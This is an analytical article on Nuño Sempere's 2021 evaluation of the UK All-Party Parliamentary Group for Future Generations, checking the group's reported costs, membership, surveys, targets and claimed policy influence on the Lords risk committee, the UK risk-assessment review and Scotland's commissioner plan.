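# Nuño Sempere's 2021 evaluation of the UK All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations

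## The parliamentary group and Sempere's 2021 post

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations (the Group) is a cross-party group in the UK Parliament that tries to get MPs and peers to take account of future generations. Nuño Sempere (2021) gave it one short section in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, a long post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He judged the Group very cheap and its work promising, although it had not yet changed any government policy, and he leaned towards letting it grow. He was confident that it was cheap but much less confident of the rest.

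### What an all-party group is

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal group of MPs and peers who share an interest in one topic. It has no formal powers and no public funding, so many of the more active ones rely on charities or companies, as *APPG on Future Generations impact report* (weeatquince, 2020) explains. Sam Hilton, who wrote the report under the name weeatquince, ran the Group's secretariat from 2019 to early 2021.

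The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2015) set the rules when the Group began. An APPG had to admit any member of either House and meet at least twice a year. It needed at least four elected officers, with an MP in the chair and at least one officer each from the government side and the main opposition party. Groups could accept outside help, but they had to list in a public register any source that gave more than £1,500 in a calendar year. They also had to list any outside organisation that provided a secretariat worth more than that, meaning the staff who run the events, the membership list and the research. Parliament has since tightened the rules. From 31 March 2024, according to PoliticsHome's *Charities Suffer From APPG Rule Changes* (2024), each group must have exactly four officers and at least 20 members. APPGs were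 common, with 553 in existence before that year's general election.

An APPG is easy to confuse with a select committee, which is an official body of Parliament with clerks and the power to require evidence from the government. The Commissioner's guide tells APPGs to avoid this confusion and requires them to print a disclaimer on every report. APPGs sometimes hold "inquiries", but Lancaster University's *Work with All-Party Parliamentary Groups (APPGs)* warns academics that these carry less weight than official ones. This applies to the Group's inquiry on long-term thinking in policy-making, which took up a good part of its research time.

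### How the Group began

The idea came from a paper by Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2018), *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making*, which compared institutions that represent future people in Finland, Hungary, Israel, Scotland, Singapore and Wales, and examined why some had lasted and others had not. The most powerful ones fared badly. Israel's Commission for Future Generations had what amounted to a veto over legislation, but lasted only from 2001 to 2006. Hungary's commissioner could call for a stop to activities that damaged the environment, with police backing, but kept those powers for only about four years. Finland's Committee for the Future, which has little formal power, has existed since 1993.

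Jones and colleagues concluded from this that a British body should start without substantive powers. They admitted that this left a dilemma, since politicians tend to abolish institutions strong enough to protect future generations and tolerate those too weak to do so. They called an APPG a "good first step", perhaps towards a select committee. They thought a group without powers could still matter. It brings rival parties together, which makes an issue look like common ground, and it can invite ministers to speak. Members who disagree with their party's line can use it to get a subject discussed within the party, and it gives charities and campaigners access to politicians.

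Cambridge students set up the Group in October 2017, a few months before the paper appeared in print. They were supported by the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to human survival. CSER reported that the first meeting elected the MP Daniel Zeichner as chair, and that the officers included Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a co-founder of CSER. By the parliamentary launch on 22 January 2018, the Group had seventeen MPs and peers besides Zeichner, and its student secretariat was based at CSER.

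Students and volunteers ran the group for about a year and a half. In March 2019 it had 23 parliamentarians on its list, and its events, roughly one every three months, drew many outside guests but few MPs or peers. That month Hilton and Caroline Baylon became its first paid staff, sharing the equivalent of one full-time job.

### Its theory of change

The 2020 report sets out the Group's theory of change, meaning the steps by which it expects its work to produce results. The secretariat researches policy proposals, builds up the membership and supports parliamentarians who campaign for change. The Group expects those parliamentarians to press the government, and expects this pressure to improve the government's long-term decision-making in general and its handling of catastrophic risks in particular.

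The Group can affect policy only through the MPs and peers. The secretariat controls its own research and events and can recruit members, but it cannot make ministers act. Growth in membership is therefore evidence about the early steps in the theory of change, but only weak evidence about the last one. Hilton wrote that, with no policy yet changed, the Group's cost-effectiveness depended largely on "believing the theory of change makes sense". Sempere believed it did, calling the theory straightforward and plausible. He also added a step, for which he offered no evidence, in which success in the UK prompts similar changes in other countries, especially in Europe.

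### What the post tried to do

The post covers twelve organisations associated with longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. The organisations range from university institutes to the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. Sempere wanted to see how useful a "quantified evaluation" would be for such organisations. His point of comparison was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that estimates how much good a donation does so that donors can rank charities.

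Sempere did not produce such numbers, which would have required him to resolve and quantify the remaining uncertainties about each organisation and then convert the results to a common unit. He mentioned a few candidates for the unit, including quality-adjusted research projects and the "microtopia", a millionth of the value of an ideal longtermist future. With a common unit, even very rough estimates could be enough to choose between organisations. If one yielded between 1 and 1,000,000 units of good and another yielded between 0.01 and 1,000 for the same outlay, Sempere would pick the first, even though the ranges overlap. Without a common unit, it is hard to compare a parliamentary group with a research institute, and he said he was uncertain how the Group compared with the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

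He also suspected a more fundamental problem than a shortage of time. He noted that longtermists hope to do more good by working where results are harder to measure, which conflicts with trying to evaluate that work.

For each organisation, Sempere wrote a list of questions, some tentative answers and, in most cases, a few forecasts. The amount of calculation in his answers depended on what the organisation had published. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works on emergency food supplies, had a model of its own impact. When Sempere put his own inputs into it, the probability that an extra donation to emergency food beat one to AI safety fell from about 95% to about 50%. He had no such model to rework for the Group, because the 2020 report did not give a full cost-effectiveness estimate and left that judgement to donors. He listed four sources: that report, the Forum's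 page of posts about the Group, the Group's website, and a page on the Peter Principle, the idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do. Nearly all the facts in his section on the Group therefore come from the Group itself.

Sempere labelled the whole post "fairly uncertain" and cautioned readers against using the evaluations in real decisions as they stood. He also published his error rates from two earlier reviews. He had made two significant mistakes and about half a dozen minor ones in a review of 24 grants, and significant errors on at least three of the ten prize-winning Forum posts he reviewed. At those rates, between one and four of the twelve evaluations in the 2021 post would contain a significant error. He moved three evaluations to an appendix because he trusted them less, but the Group's was not one of them.

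Sempere told a reader who asked that he estimated the whole project had taken two weeks to a month, not working full-time. He had not recorded the time he spent on each organisation, but an even split gives less than two working days for each.

### The eight questions

Sempere's questions about the Group were, in paraphrase:

1. Is it bringing about substantial change?
2. Is it building the capacity to bring about change?
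3. Does it have enough proposals or practical advice for ministers to act on?
4. What harm might it do?
5. How far does a lack of money hold it back?
6. How strong is its network of advisers?
7. Is it cost-effective?
8. Does it have room to grow?

Sempere took the Group's word that it had not yet changed government policy. He saw promise in one part of its work, capacity building, which means gaining contacts, standing and knowledge for later use. He thought the Group had few proposals to bring forward, and mostly blamed the longtermist community for not having decided what to ask governments for. He did not really know who the advisers were, but would have been happier if they came mostly from the Future of Humanity Institute. He had doubts about much of the research at CSER and counted the Group's closeness to it against the Group. He was more positive about growth, writing that if the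 Group wanted to expand and had someone in mind to hire, it would be "at the top of my list".

Sempere said he was "very sure" that the Group was a very inexpensive opportunity and "less sure about other considerations". Its low cost does not by itself settle any of the eight questions. Whether the Group was cost-effective also depends on what it achieved, and Sempere had an impression of that but no estimate.

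### Attribution and counterfactual impact

Hilton defined two measures in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (weeatquince, 2025), a review of the Group's past claims. They help to estimate what an organisation's money achieved when several organisations pushed for the same policy. Attribution is the share of all the outside work behind a policy change that one organisation did, and the shares add up to 100% across organisations. Counterfactual impact is the probability that the change would not have happened without the organisation, and these probabilities need not add up to 100%.

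Hilton illustrates the difference between counterfactual impact and attribution with a policy change that takes ten steps, each carried out by a different organisation. If the change fails when any step is missing, every organisation can claim a counterfactual impact of 100%, which adds up to 1,000%. If the steps took equal work, each organisation has an attribution of only 10%. Conversely, an organisation that did nearly all the campaigning for something ministers had already decided to do would have a high attribution and a counterfactual impact close to zero.

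Sempere gave no figure for either measure and described a world without the Group only in words. In that world, he wrote, anyone who later worked out a longtermist policy agenda would have to learn how Parliament works from scratch, whereas the Group gave them a head start of more than two years. The figures that exist are the Group's own. *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) contains the first set. It was published that October, about four months after Sempere's post, and Hilton revised some of the figures in 2025.

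### Forecasts and reception

Sempere alone made the 27 forecasts for the post, and he recorded them on Foretold, a forecasting platform. At the end of his section on the Group, he says he felt "fairly positive" about its chances of success and includes an image of the forecasts. Stored text copies of the post, including the one on Sempere's site, omit the image, so they lack the questions and probabilities.

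A reader asked in the comments what the post was for. Sempere replied that he had mainly wanted to see whether this sort of evaluation was possible, to learn more about the organisations, and to show what his kind of research could do. He had not aimed to guide small donors, though he did not object to doing so. He saw feedback to the organisations as a sanity check. For example, if nobody pushed back in the comments, he would think it a good idea for the Group to expand, though he doubted that the suggestion would be news to its staff.

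No commenter discussed Sempere's assessment of the Group, and their silence is weak evidence that he had it right. People with inside knowledge did comment on other parts of the post, and they found things to correct. Denkenberger, replying for ALLFED, explained how its estimates fitted together, and Sempere accepted that he had probably misread one of them and changed his model. Another commenter pointed out that the Future of Humanity Institute's biosecurity team was larger than its web page suggested.

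In its 2021 report, under the heading "Independent assessment", the Group described Sempere's review as generally positive and quoted his lines about low costs, hiring and pay, but omitted his warning against relying on the evaluations. Sempere was outside the Group, but he had taken the cost figure from its 2020 report.

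## What the group's own reports show about its cost and activities

Nearly all the evidence on the Group's work between 2019 and 2021 comes from two impact reports written by the staff who did the work, partly to show funders what their money had bought. The reports include enough detail, including missed targets, for readers to check some of the claims against each other.

### What it cost

Sempere wrote that the Group spent "roughly $40k for one full-time employee during 2020" and showed no working. He probably started from the total in the 2020 report, about £38,000 for the fifteen months from March 2019 to May 2020. That is £30,400 a year, or a little under $40,000 at $1.30 to the pound. (He may instead have rounded £38,000 and typed the wrong currency sign, which would give the same figure by accident.)

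The money was used to employ two people part-time. Hilton worked four days a week for £29,250 and Baylon one day a week for £7,300, so each cost the equivalent of about £29,000 a year for full-time work. Travel, events and other expenses came to about £1,500. Sempere knew there were two employees and thought they "could be paid better".

Only five of the fifteen months fell in 2020. That spring the Group hired Natasha Brian full time, and its spending rose. Brian and Hilton put the cost of the next thirteen months at £63,500. If spending was even within each period, the Group spent about £47,000 in the calendar year 2020, about 50% more than Sempere's figure implies. The cost per post rose much less, as shown in the table, where the yearly figures are calculated from the two reports' totals.

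| | March 2019 to May 2020 | June 2020 to June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported spending | £38,000 | £63,500 |
| Staff, in full-time posts | about 1 | 1.72 |
| Yearly spending per full-time post | £30,400 | £34,100 |
| Events | 11 | 13 |
| Members at or near the end | 75 | 108 |

Cash spending leaves out part of the cost. Hilton and Baylon could have earned more elsewhere, and the 2020 report suggests treating the difference as their donation to the Group. On that basis, the first period cost about £80,000, more than twice the cash figure. A donor needs to cover only the cash figure, but Sempere wanted to know how much good organisations do with the resources they use, and the larger figure is more accurate for that purpose. It still excludes unpaid help from Martin Rees and CSER staff, and the work that the office of Lord Bird, the Group's co-chair, put into their joint campaign.

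Including the lost salaries, the Group cost about £64,000 a year for one full-time post. This is still very little for an organisation, but unremarkable for one experienced professional. The Group cost little mostly because it was very small and its staff accepted low pay.

Brian and Hilton also reported one major policy win for about every £35,000 spent. They counted three wins over the two periods, on combined spending of £101,500, or about £34,000 per win. If the first period cost £80,000, the figure rises to about £48,000. These figures exclude anything other organisations spent on the same changes.

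The Group had almost no reserves. It had £81,085 in hand or expected in August 2020, according to its *Future Generations Strategy 2020-21* (2020), and this had to last until the end of 2021. Planned costs left £685 for contingencies. Brian and Hilton gave the shortage of money as a key reason Hilton cut his hours at the end of 2020. By June 2022 the Group had received over $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*. That is more than twice what the Group reported spending up to June 2021, but some of the money may have arrived later or covered later work.

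### Members, events and talk in Parliament

The membership list grew from 23 MPs and peers in March 2019 to 75 in April 2020 and 108 in June 2021. The secretariat recruited by inviting MPs and peers who had come to an event or a relevant debate, and joining committed them to very little. The list therefore shows how many parliamentarians the Group could approach with some hope of a reply, but not how many would do anything. Brian and Hilton thought that seven MPs and at least four peers, about a tenth of the list, were willing to champion the cause actively.

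The party balance also matters because the Group's theory of change relies on members pressing the government. In June 2021 the list had 38 Labour members and 29 Conservatives, when the Conservatives had a large majority in the Commons. The Group had aimed for at least a quarter of its members to be Conservative, and narrowly exceeded this target.

Attendance is a somewhat better sign of interest, because an MP has to give up an hour. In 2021 median attendance was 13 parliamentarians, against a target of ten, and MPs made up 40% of those who came. All events in the second period were online, which made them easier to attend, so attendance is harder to compare with that at earlier events.

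According to the 2020 report, more than 50 parliamentarians attended the annual general meeting in 2020, up from eight in 2019. The report also lists 14 MPs and 37 peers, a total of 51, at the launch of the Future Generations Bill in February 2020, the same month as the annual meeting. The two were therefore probably one event. If so, the comparison is between an ordinary annual meeting and the launch of a campaign for which Lord Bird's office was also gathering support.

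Another count became wrong when it was repeated. Brian and Hilton wrote that "over 32 cross-party Parliamentarians and senior civil servants" attended an online launch in February 2021. Later in the report, they list nine MPs, 14 peers and nine officials and parliamentary staff, a total of 32 people, 23 of them parliamentarians. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, later recommended the Group to donors. Its *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* gives the audience as 32 parliamentarians "as well as civil servants". The difference is small, but it shows that an outside organisation can recommend a group without checking the figures it repeats.

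The secretariat also measured how often speakers in Parliament used the phrase "future generations", relative to the word "and" to allow for changes in the amount of debate. By this measure, use of the phrase rose by 40% between March 2019 and May 2020. The Group was helping to promote a bill with "Future Generations" in its title, so debates on the bill raised the count. Hilton acknowledged this in the 2020 report and had not managed to separate those mentions from the rest.

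The 2020 report also puts use of the phrase at roughly two and a half times its level when the Group began in October 2017. If use rose by 40% after March 2019, it had already risen by nearly 80% before the Group had any paid staff, so something else was probably making the phrase popular. The count is consistent with some influence by the Group, but doesn't show how much.

In 2025 Hilton complained that policy organisations often count evidence of work, such as meetings and newspaper mentions, as impact. Brian and Hilton came close to doing this in the impact chapter of their 2021 report, where they cited 266 media pieces about a report on public support for long-term thinking, with a claimed global reach of 92 million. They listed these under "momentum", though, separately from the policy changes.

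### Research

The 2020 report describes research as "about half of our work", but its breakdown of staff time gives 35%, made up of 20% for the inquiry into long-term policy making and 15% for other policy research. Some of the events were inquiry sessions, and counting them as research brings the share closer to half but still below it. In the second period, research fell to 25% of staff time and campaigning took up 35%. Staff made all these estimates from memory.

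By May 2020, the secretariat had interviewed nine experts for the inquiry and held five evidence sessions, with eight MPs and 17 peers attending at least one. Witnesses over the two periods included former heads of the Civil Service, a former ambassador to NATO and the economist Angus Deaton, so a secretariat of one or two people could evidently get very senior people to talk to it. Hilton expected the inquiry to have about as much impact as well-known reports on existential risk, such as the *Malicious Use of AI Report*, but it was still unpublished in October 2021.

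The Group launched its main finished product, a paper on risk management in the UK by Hilton and Baylon, in February 2021. Hilton and Baylon interviewed twelve current and former civil servants, including some from the Cabinet Office, the Ministry of Defence and Public Health England. The paper's title refers to lessons from the pandemic, but most of the interviews took place in 2019, before COVID-19, according to the APPG for Future Generations' *our research*. They criticised the government for relying on "reasonable worst-case scenarios" and looking only two years ahead. A Conservative and a Labour MP each wrote a foreword. A paper on food security by Hilton and Sahil Shah, a specialist who worked with ALLFED, followed in June 2021.

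The publications show that the staff could produce research, and the forewords from two parties show that politicians were willing to be publicly associated with it. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the risk paper changed government policy. Hilton had not written up much of the earlier research. He had used it to advise civil servants and other organisations, including CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute, so its value depends on what they did with his advice.

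### Surveys

In June 2020 the secretariat asked its contacts whether the Group "(or Sam)" had had a positive impact on their work "in any way". Eighteen people answered yes. They worked for about a dozen organisations, including the civil service, the government of Gibraltar, CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute and 80,000 Hours. The 2020 report does not give the number of people surveyed, or how many answered "possibly" or "no". It says the secretariat did not try hard to get everyone to reply, and concludes that others may have benefited too. It is just as likely that people who had found the Group useless did not reply.

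Respondents could also truthfully answer yes to the question because of just one useful introduction, or because of help that Hilton gave personally. The survey is reasonable evidence that at least 18 people benefited in some way from the Group, but it cannot show how much they benefited or how typical they were.

The 2021 survey asked about more specific effects. All respondents agreed that the Group had helped their work, 73% that it had helped them to consider long-termism in policy making, and 64% that it had made them more aware of catastrophic risks. Brian and Hilton did not give the number of respondents. The percentages would fit eleven respondents, or a multiple of eleven, since 73% is eight out of eleven, 64% is seven, and the finer breakdowns of 27%, 36% and 55% match three, four and six. If there were eleven, the four who did not agree that the Group had made them more aware of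 catastrophic risks may have been experts who already knew about them.

Nobody published a survey of the Group's MPs and peers, the people who mattered most to the theory of change. They could have reported whether the Group's briefings had led them to ask a question or press a minister. Brian and Hilton sent their survey to "non-Parliamentary networks", and the organisations in the earlier survey were mostly universities, charities and government departments.

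### Targets

In August 2020 the Group set 27 targets for roughly the following year and aimed to meet 80% of them. Brian and Hilton reported that it met 59%. Setting targets in advance and reporting a shortfall is better practice than picking out successes afterwards. Of all the measures in the two reports, the staff had the least room to present their work favourably on this one.

The Group still had some leeway in grading itself, because one target changed between its strategy and its 2021 report. The strategy called for the Group to "increase submission of PQs" (parliamentary questions, which ministers must answer) by having five members willing to submit them. In the 2021 report, the Group kept only the five willing members as the target and recorded a success, while admitting that "we rarely submit PQs". The Group's tally also probably leaves out one success. It lists 13 "great", 2 "done",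 6 partial and 5 failed, for a total of 26. Fifteen successes out of 26 would be 58%, whereas the reported 59% matches 16 out of 27.

The percentage also gives every target the same weight, so each of the two policy targets, which the Group recorded as met, counts no more than improving the website's appearance. Four targets were administrative, such as filing accounts and holding the meetings needed to stay on the register, and the Group met all four. Without them the score would be about 52%. Four of the five outright failures seem to come from the unfinished inquiry, which was unlikely to get press coverage or a meeting with the Cabinet Office before it was complete. The 59% therefore reflects one late project as well as a generally mixed year.

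### Advisers and the link with CSER

Sempere resorted to judging the Group's advisers by the 2020 report's list of organisations that had given positive feedback. That feedback came from people the Group had helped, so the list is better evidence of whom the Group advised than of who its advisers were.

Sempere explained his unease about CSER in a separate section of the same post. After a colleague told him that something was "weird" there, he skimmed the past research of the people listed on CSER's website and sorted them by whether their work seemed valuable to him as a longtermist. Of about 23 researchers, he counted about five as "aligned", about four as uncertain and about 14 as "unaligned or unproductive".

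Sempere gave no criteria that another reader could apply. He called his assessment "unmitigated inside view" and reported that commenters had found it "almost unfairly subjective". When a reader asked what "unmitigated inside view" meant, he explained that CSER's leaders presumably thought their work valuable and probably knew more about it than he did. He thought he should have averaged his impression with theirs, but he had not. The reader replied that this was true of every organisation in the post. Sempere agreed, and said it had stood out here because his verdict was so negative.

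Sempere was right that the Group and CSER were close. The Group's strategy states that it was "officially affiliated" with CSER, and Hilton and Baylon wrote the risk paper as CSER research affiliates. The Group's *About the Secretariat* describes the two as working closely together.

It is less clear that this counts against the Group, because Sempere's count concerns the average CSER researcher and the Group dealt with particular people, such as Rees. Sempere agreed that CSER had a few strong researchers, and they might have been enough. The Group also worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, whose advice Sempere would have preferred, and drew much of its evidence from officials who belonged to neither organisation. Sempere did not name any poor advice that the Group had taken from CSER, and his reservation carries less weight without an example.

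### Old figures and a borrowed endorsement

The figures in the 2020 report run to the end of May 2020, and Sempere published his evaluation on 24 June 2021. Between those dates, the Group held nearly all of the 13 events listed in its next report. Sempere gave its membership as 75 when it was over 100, and wrote that it had two employees when it had three. He did not mention the risk paper, which had come out four months earlier. Hilton, who had done most of the work Sempere was judging, was by then working a day a week or less. Most of this information was in the 2021 report, which did not appear until October.

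The 2021 report quotes a passage from Sempere's review that opens with the $40,000 figure. The figure was already out of date, since the same report gives the new cost as £63,500.

Brian and Hilton also wrote that the review had "independently compared" the Group to similar organisations, although Sempere had not ranked the twelve.

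## Influence on policy, and what would have happened anyway

Sempere wrote that the Group had "successfully lobbied" the House of Lords to set up a committee on risk, but that by its own account it had "not yet caused any actual changes" to government policy. These statements are compatible, since the Lords choose their own committees and ministers need not act on a committee's recommendations. Both came from the 2020 report, however, and by June 2021 the second was open to dispute. The UK government had promised in March to review how it assesses risks, and the Scottish National Party (SNP) had proposed a law on long-term thinking in its manifesto that spring. Brian and Hilton claimed the review and the proposed law as successes in October.

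### The Lords committee on risk

The Lords regularly set up one-year committees on topics that members propose and a Liaison Committee picks. After COVID-19 arrived, the Group asked for a committee on how the UK manages risk. Martin Rees made the formal proposal, one of 24 submitted by the deadline of 31 March 2020.

The Group's accounts differ on when the Lords approved the new committee. Hilton's 2025 retrospective gives April 2020, but he wrote in August 2020 that the approval had come just as he finished the 2020 report. Parliamentary records fit the earlier account. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *A Covid-19 Committee* (2020) explains that the Liaison Committee had planned to choose in April but paused because of the pandemic and postponed the choice until mid-June. Its *Decisions Document* (2020) shows that it shortlisted Rees's proposal and two others on 17 June. Hansard (2020),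 the official record of debates, shows that the House approved the new committee on 29 July. The House appointed the committee's members on 15 October. The approval therefore came two months after the period the 2020 report covers, although Hilton placed about three-quarters of the Group's work towards it within that period.

The 2020 report credits the Group "working with Lord Rees" and with the support of 16 other members. Sempere's summary left out Rees and the 16, which made it look as if the Group had acted alone. Two organisations that advise donors also described the Group's role, but differently. Founders Pledge wrote that the Group "supported" Rees in calling for the committee, and Giving What We Can wrote that the Group "created" it. The Founders Pledge wording is closest to the official record.

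Rees argued for his proposal on 13 July, in a hearing transcribed in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Special inquiry committee proposals 2020-21* (2020). He pointed out that the national risk register's estimate for a new virus had been up to 100 deaths. He thought that if the government multiplied the probability of such disasters by their cost, as an insurer would, it would spend billions or tens of billions of pounds on preventing or preparing for them. He said 21 peers had expressed interest, but he did not mention the Group. The Group's 16 supporters could have made up most of the 21, but Hilton did not name the supporters or say how many were peers.

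The Group probably made the Lords more likely to set up the committee, but it is unclear by how much. In 2020, Hilton thought the committee would have been unlikely without the Group, because nobody else was asking for a general investigation of risk management and most attention was on pandemics. But Rees, as a co-founder of CSER, had his own reasons to ask for one, and any peer can submit a proposal. The pandemic also helped. Lord McFall, who chaired the Liaison Committee, told the House that an inquiry into risk was "highly pertinent given our current circumstances". However, the Liaison Committee chose only two of the 24 proposals that July, so good preparation probably mattered, and a secretariat can help with that.

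The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning had 12 members, including Rees, and took written evidence from 99 sources and oral evidence from 85 witnesses, according to its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). Its members read a restricted version of the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's internal assessment of the main dangers to the country, and privately advised two successive ministers on changing it. Hilton had predicted this kind of access in 2020. The committee concluded that the government's risk assessment was too secretive and was biased against unlikely but very damaging events.

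The Group's part in the inquiry is hard to separate from CSER's. Hilton's *Written evidence (RSK0092)* drew mainly on the risk paper he had written with Baylon, and he submitted the evidence as a CSER research affiliate. CSER also had two people on the committee, Rees and its affiliate Des Browne, and two of its staff gave oral evidence. In January 2023 a Cabinet Office minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, said Rees had "fathered" the report, according to Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023).

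### What the government did with the recommendations

The committee made 30 recommendations. The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) accepted nine outright and agreed with the principle of another 18. It left one to a separate review and rejected two: a legal duty on operators of critical infrastructure to publish continuity plans, and pay for volunteers who miss work to help in an emergency.

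Several of the nine proposals the government accepted changed little. It had already set up the ministerial subcommittee that the Lords wanted, promised money for local emergency planning, and begun rewriting its biological security strategy. In another case it agreed only to consider running a course. The government promised to think further about the most ambitious proposal, an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Chief Risk Officer. It also wrote that it had "identified separately" many of the improvements, through its own reviews and a report by the National Audit Office.

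In 2020 Hilton had expected the committee to change policy partly because governments implement about 40% of select committee recommendations, a figure he took from a 2013 study by Meghan Benton and Meg Russell. The study covered House of Commons committees, which are permanent and mostly follow one department each. This was a temporary Lords committee whose subject crossed many departments, so the rate may not apply to it. If it did, the government would have implemented 12 of its 30 recommendations, including some it was going to carry out anyway.

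### The review of risk assessment

Hilton and Baylon's risk paper called for the government to change how it assesses national risks. According to Brian and Hilton, Cabinet Office staff promised in a November 2020 email to review the method. The government then publicly promised "to review our approach to risk assessment" in the March 2021 Integrated Review, which set out its policy on security, defence, development and foreign affairs.

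Brian and Hilton had some good evidence that the paper mattered. The Deputy National Security Adviser wrote to thank Hilton for contributing to the Integrated Review, and someone had apparently passed the paper to John Bew, who led that review. Two senior civil servants who worked on risk came to the paper's launch. The letter is the strongest evidence because the adviser was in a position to know, but it concerned the Integrated Review as a whole, and officials write such letters fairly freely.

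The timing gives the Group's case less support. The Cabinet Office email came three months before the launch, so only a draft, or Hilton's earlier contacts with officials, could have prompted it. In July 2020, when Rees presented his proposal for a Lords committee, Earl Howe, then Deputy Leader of the House of Lords, told him on behalf of the government that the Integrated Review "will look at the risk assessment process". The subject was therefore on the government's agenda at least four months before the email. Hilton had been interviewing civil servants since 2019 and could have helped to put it there, but the government had plenty of other reasons to look at its methods, because it was in the middle of a pandemic it had failed to foresee.

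Brian and Hilton put the chance that the review would have happened anyway at 33%. They would have said less than 10% before writing the paper, but they had succeeded so easily that they wondered whether their request already matched internal plans. Howe's remark suggests that it did. The review was probably more likely than not to happen without the Group.

The review of the risk assessment led to changes. The Cabinet Office called it the most substantial since the early 2000s, with contributions from several hundred people and outside scrutiny by the Royal Academy of Engineering. Two of the changes match complaints in Hilton and Baylon's paper. The government agreed to assess more than one scenario for a risk where this would reduce uncertainty, and to look up to five years ahead instead of two. It kept the two-year limit for many malicious threats, which it thought too uncertain to assess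 further ahead. The Lords committee had also asked for several scenarios and a five-year view, along with a 15-year assessment for some risks, so it is impossible to say which request led to these changes.

Hilton looked again in December 2025 and found a "noticeable improvement" in how the government identifies risks. The public National Risk Register, which is based on the internal assessment, had become more detailed and appeared to rely less on reasonable worst-case scenarios. It still left out some very unlikely disasters, such as a super-volcano eruption. It also left out risks from AI, though the government covered AI in other documents.

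Hilton saw much less progress on accountability. The Cabinet Office had a new Head of Resilience, but the post had no statutory powers. He also found no sign that the government had kept a 2023 promise to invite outside experts to challenge its risk assessment. According to Hansard, however, the government's speaker said in the January 2023 debate that the latest assessment had involved "a great deal of external challenge". Both could be right if the government consulted widely once but did not do so regularly. The public spending rules, which the Lords committee had blamed for discouraging long-term investment in prevention, had not changed.

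Other organisations also worked on these changes. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a UK policy organisation, pressed the government to adopt the recommendations. It called the government's Resilience Framework "a promising step" but wanted more done. More recently, the UK Government broadly agreed with the COVID-19 Inquiry's recommendations on preparedness, which gave it a separate reason to act. In July 2025 it published a Resilience Action Plan that promised more outside scrutiny, and the UK Government (2026) has since reported on the plan's progress.

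The Lords returned to the subject in January 2026 with a new committee on national resilience, which is due to report by 30 November, according to the Hazards Forum (2026). Its chair, Baroness Coussins, said it would ask "direct questions about funding and accountability", the two areas where Hilton had found the least progress.

### Scotland's plan for a commissioner

Philippa Whitford, an SNP MP and vice-chair of the Group, became interested in a future generations law for Scotland after one of the Group's events. The secretariat introduced her to Sophie Howe, then Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, and helped Whitford draft a resolution for the SNP conference, which passed it by a large majority in November 2020. The secretariat then arranged a meeting between Whitford and charities, including Oxfam Scotland, to build support for putting the idea in the party's manifesto.

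The manifesto promised a Wellbeing and Sustainable Development Bill, which would make public bodies consider the long-term consequences of their decisions. Brian and Hilton thought the charities were largely responsible for the bill's title, since the resolution had asked for a bill named after "Current and Future Generations". They date the manifesto to April 2020, before the resolution existed, but must mean April 2021, the month before the Scottish election.

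The manifesto passage that Brian and Hilton quote does not mention a commissioner. They say the promise of one came later, when two Green members joined the Scottish Government and one of them, Patrick Harvie, became responsible for appointing a commissioner. This happened in August 2021, so the May 2021 date in Hilton's retrospective is too early for the commissioner plan. The secretariat's work leads fairly directly to the promised duty on public bodies, but the Greens may have had their own reasons to want a commissioner. Brian and Hilton did not consider this possibility when they estimated that the Group had done 95% of the work.

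The plan then stalled. The Scottish Government held a consultation in 2023. Most respondents supported a duty to think long-term, but they were divided on whether Scotland needed a commissioner. That year the government also proposed a new statement of its overall purpose, to improve the wellbeing of people in Scotland "now and in the future", which would encourage long-term thinking without requiring it.

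Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced her own Wellbeing and Sustainable Development Bill. In December 2025, Hilton thought it unlikely to pass before the May 2026 election. If the Scottish Parliament doesn't pass a bill by the end of a session, the bill lapses and its supporters have to start again. More than four years after the promise, Scotland had neither the law nor the commissioner.

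### The scores in 2021 and 2025

Brian and Hilton scored the two later successes in 2021. Hilton revised the scores in 2025, when he merged the review of risk assessment with the Lords committee.

| | Year | Impact | Attribution | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of risk assessment | 2021 | High | 85% | 67% |
| Review and Lords committee together | 2025 | Medium | 50% | 67% |
| Scottish commissioner plan | 2021 | Medium | 95% | 95% |
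| Scottish commissioner plan | 2025 | Low | 45% | 95% |

The Lords committee, the only success Sempere knew about, has never had its own score. The 67% in the merged row is the old figure for the risk review.

Hilton cut the attribution shares because other organisations had kept up the pressure after 2021. That is a sensible correction, but he left both counterfactual figures unchanged, even though the outcomes in 2021 were promises and he was assessing in 2025 what had come of them.

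Any chance that other campaigners would have got the same result later lowers the probability that it depended on the Group. Suppose there was a 95% chance that Scotland would not have made its promise without the Group, and that, without the promise, other campaigners would have had a 30% chance of getting the same result by another route. The chance that the result depended on the Group is then 95% × 70%, or about 67%. The same assumption lowers the figure for the risk review from 67% to 47%. The 30% is only an illustration.

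Two arguments could support Hilton's decision. Other organisations may have been able to campaign effectively only because the Group had already won a promise they could hold ministers to, in which case the chance of another route was close to zero. Or the Group's own follow-up may have been essential, which would push the figure back up. Hilton's account does not fit the second argument, since he wrote that other organisations had "picked up the slack". The first may be partly true of Scotland. But Scotland still has no commissioner, so the 95% chance that the result would not have happened without the Group can only refer to the promise.

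It is also unclear in all the scores who counts as the Group. Brian and Hilton credited the Scottish success to the Group, "especially" Whitford, and Rees, who proposed the Lords committee, was an officer of the Group. If members' work counts, high attribution shares are reasonable. But donors paid only for the secretariat, and Whitford and Rees would have been in Parliament without it. Donors should care about what the staff added to what these two would have done anyway, and that share must be smaller.

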